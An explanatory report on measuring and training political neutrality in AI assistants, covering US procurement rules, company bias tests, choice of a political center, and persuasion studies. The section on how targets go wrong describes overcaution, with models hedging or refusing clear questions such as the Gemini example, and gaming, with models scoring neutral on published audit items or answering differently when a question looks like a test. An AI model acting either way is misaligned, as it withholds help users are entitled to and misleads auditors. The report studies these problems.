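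Even with these weaknesses, the replay measures how often a model takes a side at all, which forced answers can't. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had to support or oppose every survey proposal, and its answers placed it among the more conservative models, though still on the Democratic side. In the replayed conversations, the judges labeled 79.6% of its replies neutral, so most of its users would rarely have encountered the position the survey measured.

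### What the US government requires

The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor violates these terms and doesn't fix the violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

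The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. For every new language model contract, they must ask the vendor for

- an acceptable use policy;
- documentation of the model, the system or the data, which often includes evaluation scores;
- resources that help users, such as tutorials;
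- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance gives one example of such a test, comparing answers to pairs of prompts on political topics, but doesn't require agencies to run one. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Neither document names a center, a population, a scale or a maximum distance from any point. The order's only example of an ideology is one that the order's supporters associate with the left. The neutrality principle is mainly about what developers intend and disclose. A model that leans left without anyone intending it might comply, while a developer who deliberately trained a model toward the median voter might have to disclose that as a political judgment.

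Critics have objected to weak enforcement and to the discretion the rules create. Hickok (2026) faults the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has since drafted a standard contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised version requires contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in line with the principles. The agency took comments on it until August 3, 2026. EPIC, a privacy organization, and its coalition partners warn that the draft would let the government test models with its own benchmarks while leaving "ideological neutrality" undefined. An administration could then decide after the fact which answers were partisan.

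That objection is a good argument for specifying some reference point in advance. A published median can be harder to manipulate than an undefined standard, even if it is a poor definition of neutrality. A published approval test with a fixed pass mark would limit officials' discretion in the same way.

### How the companies test themselves

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, such as a request to argue for a policy and a matching request to argue against it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reuses the method, describes a dataset of 60 broad categories and nine task types. A language model grades whether the two answers are even-handed, how fully each complies with the request, and how much each hedges, for example by adding caveats or opposing arguments.

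Amayuelas and colleagues, who adopted this rubric, subtract the score for the supporting answer from the score for the opposing one. A positive difference means that the model refused or hedged more when asked to argue against the policy. Each answer is compared with the answer to the opposite request, so the method needs no reference population. It detects unequal help, which approval ratings of single answers can miss. But two equally poor essays would show no difference, which is one reason to read the refusal scores as well.

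OpenAI also has a language model grade answers to political prompts for five kinds of bias. The prompts vary in their political direction and in how charged they are. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog that disputes the results, OpenAI said that its newest model had reduced political bias by 30% and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of it. The Washington Post's figure of 80% came from a later model, different prompts and a different definition, so it and OpenAI's 0.01% don't contradict each other.

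Stray and colleagues criticize the evaluations by Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic. They write that all three companies test only for a liberal or conservative slant in the American sense, don't use human ratings, and don't rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "balance". They also call the methods proprietary and opaque, which is too harsh on Anthropic, since it released its test as open source. By these descriptions, none of the three companies measures an assistant's distance from the center of any population.

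Hall's main complaint is that Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models as graders. A model may miss a slant it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. In the 2025 study, models' judgments of political slant often differed from those of the Americans who rated the same answers. If a company has people on both political sides check a random sample of the grades, it should publish how often they disagree with the model, separately for each side.

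### Which sides count, and for how much

Measuring approval still requires an anchor population, because someone has to decide whose approval to measure. Stray and colleagues recruited only Americans and divided them by one question per issue. The choice of question determines who falls on each side, much as a cutpoint does. For student debt, the paper gives two versions of the question, one about canceling $10,000 and one with no limit, and a person who favors limited forgiveness could fall on different sides. People in the middle also have to join a side, so the method has no separate place for the moderates that a median represents.

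Adding a side can change which answer is the most neutral. Suppose that three groups would rate two possible answers like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A is clearly better if only the first two groups count as sides, but if the third group counts equally, B has more equal approval across the groups and a higher minimum approval. The ratings don't determine whether the third group should count as a side.

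Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by a form of proportional representation. Given a number of sides, k, the method finds k positions that fairly represent the population. Any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed representation. With two sides, a group needs half the population to be guaranteed representation. A group of 15% is guaranteed it only if k is at least 7, and an answer that presents seven positions would be tedious to read. This rule is better than letting a developer pick the sides, but the developer still picks k and the population.

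Comparing approval across sides also requires choosing how to weight them. Suppose 80% of people are on one side of an issue and 20% are on the other. One answer gets approval of 0.80 from the majority and 0.40 from the minority, and another gets 0.60 from both. If each person counts equally, the first answer does better, with an average of 0.72 against 0.60. Maximum equal approval favors the second because it counts each side equally. A median voter standard counts each person equally, so the two definitions of neutrality use different ideas of equality, and neither is obviously right.

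Stray and colleagues defend equal weights partly because equal weights protect minorities, who often have less power. They also acknowledge the criticism that treating unequal groups identically can preserve the inequality, and they allow for weights based on each side's size. But equal weights give the same protection to an unpopular minority and to a group hostile to minorities. The researchers would exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, and a developer would have to decide how far that exclusion extends.

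The choice of population matters most when an assistant is used in more than one country. The American sample has two large sides on whether the government should guarantee health coverage. In a country where nearly everyone supports public coverage, the opponents might not qualify as a side, and the same balanced answer would give half its space to a marginal view. A developer who measures approval therefore has to say which country's disagreements the assistant is balancing, just as one who uses a median has to say whose median it is.

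## What each choice of center implies for training

A developer who has chosen a center still has to decide how it should affect the assistant. The center can be a point to answer from, a band that answers must stay within, or a distribution that answers reproduce over many conversations. The developer can also use the center only for monitoring, by measuring the assistant's position before each release and having people review any release that is unexpectedly far from the center.

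### One minimum wage question, four kinds of target

Suppose an American asks an assistant how high the federal minimum wage should be. In this invented example, every Republican in the House wants between $7.25 and $10, and every Democrat wants between $15 and $20. Among voters, 80% want at least $9, 70% at least $10, 55% at least $12, 45% at least $15 and 20% at least $18. The median economist on a left-leaning panel wants $14, and the median economist on a right-leaning panel wants $11.

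| | House members | Voters | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | $10 with a narrow Republican majority, $15 with a narrow Democratic one | from $12 to just under $15 | $14 or $11, depending on the panel |
| Band | $10 to $15, the gap between the parties | $9 to $18, leaving out a fifth of voters at each end | $11 to $14, the range between the panels |
| Distribution | about half of answers at $10 or less, half at $15 or more | 30% of answers under $10, 25% from $10 to just under $15, 45% at $15 or more | the same spread as the panel's answers |
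| Alarm | no direct effect on the answer | no direct effect on the answer | no direct effect on the answer |

With a point target, the developer trains the assistant to recommend the figure in the first row. One House seat can change that figure by $5. The voters' figure is steadier, but only 10% of voters want a wage in that range. The economists' figure depends on who is on the panel, but the assistant can include the panel's predictions about jobs and pay whichever target the developer uses.

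A band leaves the assistant more freedom, including the freedom to explain the issue without naming a figure. But the House band is strange, because apart from its two ends it contains only figures that no member wants. A band also makes training less sensitive to measurement error. If x is the assistant's measured position, m is the center and w is half the width of the band, the penalties for missing a point and a band could be

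$$(x-m)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\;|x-m|-w)^2$$

With a standard error of 0.15, an assistant exactly at the center will measure more than 0.15 away from it about a third of the time. The first penalty would then push it away from the center. With w = 0.30, the second penalty is zero for about 95% of measurements of this assistant.

A distribution target is fair on average, but each user sees only one answer. One user might hear $8 and a neighbor $18, and neither would know the answers differed. The assistant could instead describe the distribution to everyone, saying that 45% of voters want at least $15 and 30% want less than $10. For this question, that is probably better than any single recommendation.

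*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a distribution target. The researchers trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate and recommend policies. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its measured political bias fell. But language models played the citizens, and simulated people tend to be much more alike than real ones. Agreement with the majority also doesn't show whether the model reproduced the share of citizens who disagreed.

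A disputed center is safest to use as an alarm, because nobody trains the assistant toward it. If the previous release explained both sides of the minimum wage debate and the new one recommended a $20 minimum, reviewers would look for the cause, which might be a flaw in the training data or new evidence about jobs. Developers can ignore an alarm, so they should publish its threshold in advance and report what they did each time a release crossed it.

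### Ordinary training already moves models

Training moves an assistant's political position even if the developer never chooses a center. Aldahoul and colleagues gave their voter questions to the base and tuned versions of three models. They ran each version five times with "support" first and five times with "oppose" first.

| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
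|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans +4.2, so a shift of 3.4 is large. The base versions mostly scored within a point of respondents who identified with neither party, except that Llama was already between the weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After tuning, all three were near the strong Democrats.

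Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the tuning stage creates or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern. The shift is well supported, but it doesn't show that the base models were neutral. All three gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, which can look moderate without being so. David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models' test scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers, and that about 42% of their responses were invalid. His later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found a mild left lean in base models using three other methods, including comparing the models' vocabulary with that of members of Congress. Tuning may therefore partly organize a lean that was already there, and a developer couldn't make an assistant neutral just by undoing the tuning.

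*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives a different account of tuning. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model usually continued political sentences in a left-wing or right-wing voice. For example, it completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster, but called abortion access a right. The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments for both sides. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose.

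Liberal replies also outnumbered conservative ones when Aldahoul and colleagues replayed real conversations, so forced choices can't be the whole explanation. But the two studies together suggest that tuning can push a model's survey answers to the left while making its open-ended writing more balanced. A developer who corrected only the survey position might make the writing less balanced.

Tam also measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Tuning shrank the range of scores along this direction more than fourfold but didn't remove the direction. Tam warns that prompts that bring out a user's partisan identity could make the model partisan again. The tuned model's scores clustered slightly on the Republican side even though its text was balanced, so zero on this internal scale is no better a political center than zero on a questionnaire.

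Training for other purposes can also change an assistant's measured political position. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) significantly changed political test scores in experiments with eight datasets for tasks such as summarization and question answering. A developer who checks an assistant's position should therefore do so after the last round of training, whatever its purpose.

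### Training toward a position on purpose

Developers can deliberately shift a model's political position with few resources. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT was trained on text from left-leaning magazines and authors, RightWingGPT on text from right-leaning ones, and DepolarizingGPT on text from a think tank that tries to combine the two sides' views. Each moved in the intended direction on political tests. According to Rozado, DepolarizingGPT reached the middle by giving moderate answers rather than a mix of strong ones. However, its center came from one think tank's idea of moderation, not from the positions of any population.

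Correcting a model's slant on one topic can also shift its slant on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers. The answers used dry academic language and avoided mentioning parties and politicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning version moved 0.168 to the left on ten other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the right-leaning version moved 0.186 to the right.

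The balanced version also ended up to the right of the original model. If the original leaned left, a developer correcting the lean would want some movement to the right, but this movement extended to subjects that the training data never mentioned. "Balanced" data can therefore change an assistant's position on issues where nobody has decided it should change.

Other behavior also changed. Graham and colleagues asked the models two sets of leading questions, one designed to draw out hard-right views and the other hard-left views, and scored how extreme the answers were.

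| Model | Extremity, hard-right questions | Extremity, hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning version gave more extreme answers to both sets, so the change wasn't simply a move along one line. Its score on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the political changes. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, with average shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, so its size may depend heavily on the model.

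Two remedies help only partly. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of general training data, the right-leaning version still shifted significantly on two of the ten subjects, and the left-leaning version on all ten. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of four small models that affect political answers on every topic. Freezing those parts during fine-tuning reduced the spillover by about 20% on average. A developer who wants a separate center for each issue will therefore have to remeasure every issue after correcting any one.

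*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes training toward balanced writing instead of a position. For each topic, the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. A language model then graded new answers from 1 (like the left example) to 5 (like the right one), and training rewarded a 3 most. Other prompts rewarded direct, substantive help. With about 1,000 prompts in all, Qwen3-14B improved on both of the researchers' measures and on Anthropic's paired-prompt test:

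| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent tone toward left and right | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Consistent helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |

The model's policy preferences also became more centrist, although they were not part of the reward, and it came closer to valuing the lives of people of different races equally. These side effects are encouraging, but the center is only the midpoint between two generated texts. If the left text is at −0.8 on a common scale and the right text is at 0.4, the training rewards a position of −0.2. The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint may be skewed in this way and that it may not be the consensus view on an issue.

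### Does a default lean change anyone's mind?

One argument for correcting a default lean is that an assistant could shift its users' opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with 1,523 Americans, using proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, participants either chatted with a model for three minutes or had no chat, then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

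The researchers picked models with especially liberal or conservative positions on each topic. They told some to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic. Participants didn't know which model they had or what its instructions were. In another group of chats, the researchers told the model to present both sides.

Steered models moved opinions 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered ones. The estimate for unsteered models was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, and the balanced chats had no detectable effect either. The steered conversations account for the average effect of 3.5 points that the paper's summary gives for all the models together.

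The result for unsteered models is informative because the researchers chose models near the extremes, but it doesn't rule out small effects. The uncertainty interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.17, and the upper end is about 1.4 points if converted in the same proportion as the paper's other results. Aldahoul and colleagues cite an effect of 0.8 points for the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race, so a single ordinary conversation could still have an effect that large. The experiment measured opinions immediately after one chat, but people use assistants repeatedly.

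The unsteered models may also have rarely argued for the positions they expressed on the survey. Their conversations ended on the side their survey answers predicted 50% of the time, compared with 60% for steered models. If the unsteered models rarely argued for their positions, the experiment shows that a lean measured by a survey may never appear in conversation, but it doesn't show that a visible lean is harmless.

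Earlier experiments found larger effects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites one with 935 voters, in which brief conversations reduced stated support for Trump among about 20% of his supporters. That experiment concerned a candidate rather than policies and used older models. The Hoover Institution reports that slanted models changed participants' minds on certain issues in a study of 300 people, which Jillian Fisher presented at its March 2025 conference.

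These results weaken the argument that a default lean should be corrected because it changes votes. They don't affect the argument that an assistant should treat its users fairly and keep their trust. They also make hidden instructions a more urgent concern than a modest lean. An audit of the plain model would miss an instruction that a company adds to its product, so auditors should test the product people use.

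### How a target can go wrong

If a developer trains an assistant on the questions auditors will ask, the assistant might score 0 on the 46 published items and still score −0.4 on similar questions left out of its training. Models may also answer differently when a question looks like a test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, telling models they were taking a political test moved most runs slightly toward the center. The researchers rightly treat this as an effect of the prompt rather than evidence of neutrality. Auditors should keep some items secret, replace them regularly and include questions phrased the way users ask them.

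Training that rewards only a balanced tone can also teach an assistant to hedge or refuse, since both are easy ways to score well. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* prevents this by multiplying the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. For example, an evasive answer might score 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a useful one scores 0.5 on both. Adding the scores favors the evasive answer by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favors the useful one by 0.25 to 0.10. The paper also tested Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models. The instructions made tone more consistent but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

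Balance does most harm where the evidence or the moral judgment is clear. Andrew Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, writes that in February 2024 Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Fisher and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Before training toward any center, a developer should list the kinds of question it doesn't apply to. For example, an assistant should report the evidence on whether minimum wages cause job losses the same way whether the median voter wants a minimum of $10 or $15.

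A target built for one country can distort answers in another. An American minimum wage band of $9 to $18 doesn't apply in Sweden, which has no statutory minimum because unions and employers negotiate pay. The topics used for consistency training are mostly American or Western, and the researchers say other political systems would need their own. If a developer uses a separate center for each country, the assistant can ask which country a question is about when that isn't clear.

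Memory complicates training toward any center, because users of the same assistant no longer get the same answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP, 2026) reports an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy just before the November midterms. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans), with no indication of whether memory was on.

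With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but an average over all users could hide it completely because opposite shifts cancel. A developer should check the assistant's distance from the center separately for each party's supporters, with memory on.

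### Approximate neutrality or openly different assistants

Fisher and colleagues argue that since perfect neutrality is impossible, developers should approximate it and choose a method that suits the situation. They describe eight methods, each with a cost:

| Method | What it means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | declining to answer | can withhold information people need |
| Avoidance | giving related information instead | can confuse users or seem to endorse something |
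| Reasonable pluralism | presenting all reasonable views | long answers, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | taking a side and labeling the bias | the answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | treating all users alike | no personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | matching each user's politics | can reinforce existing biases |
| System transparency | publishing the assistant's overall biases | the biases remain |
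| Neutrality through diversity | offering many assistants with different views | confusion, and more room for misinformation |

The methods can conflict, since the movement that the Princeton audit found is a failure under uniform neutrality but a weak form of success under reflective neutrality. Reflective neutrality seems the least neutral of the methods, because it gives two users different accounts of the same election without either knowing.

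None of the eight requires training toward a political center. A developer could use reasonable pluralism for the minimum wage question and directly answer a question about where to vote. Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would list an assistant's leans by issue and country. Ideal points would suit such a label well, because they could be used to show an assistant's distance from several centers without treating any of them as neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, calls for more research into which methods users value.

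The alternative is to let assistants differ openly. According to the Hoover Institution, several participants at its conference expected a market of models with different political values, from which users would choose. They thought this preferable to a few companies imposing one set of beliefs. It also avoids a legal obstacle, since the legal scholar Eugene Volokh told the conference that a law requiring AI models to be neutral would probably violate the First Amendment. (Rules about what the government itself buys are a different matter.)

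The main objection is that people would choose assistants that agree with them. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* warns that this could deepen polarization, and recommends accurate assistants that stay neutral on lawful views about values. Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment partly supports this worry. Models were less persuasive when they argued against a participant's party, so partisan assistants might mostly strengthen views their users already hold. But that finding contradicts the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

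Demand for partisan assistants may also be lower than their supporters expect. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. In 1870, almost 90% of urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised a link to a party, but in the 20th century newspapers increasingly competed on neutral facts. Cable television and the internet later brought partisan news back, so competition doesn't reliably produce either neutrality or variety.

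A developer can combine the two approaches by offering an even-handed default and clearly labeled alternatives. The labels would need a common scale, or "moderate" could mean the middle of Congress for one assistant and the middle of the electorate for another. The default would still need the most care, because many users will probably never change it.
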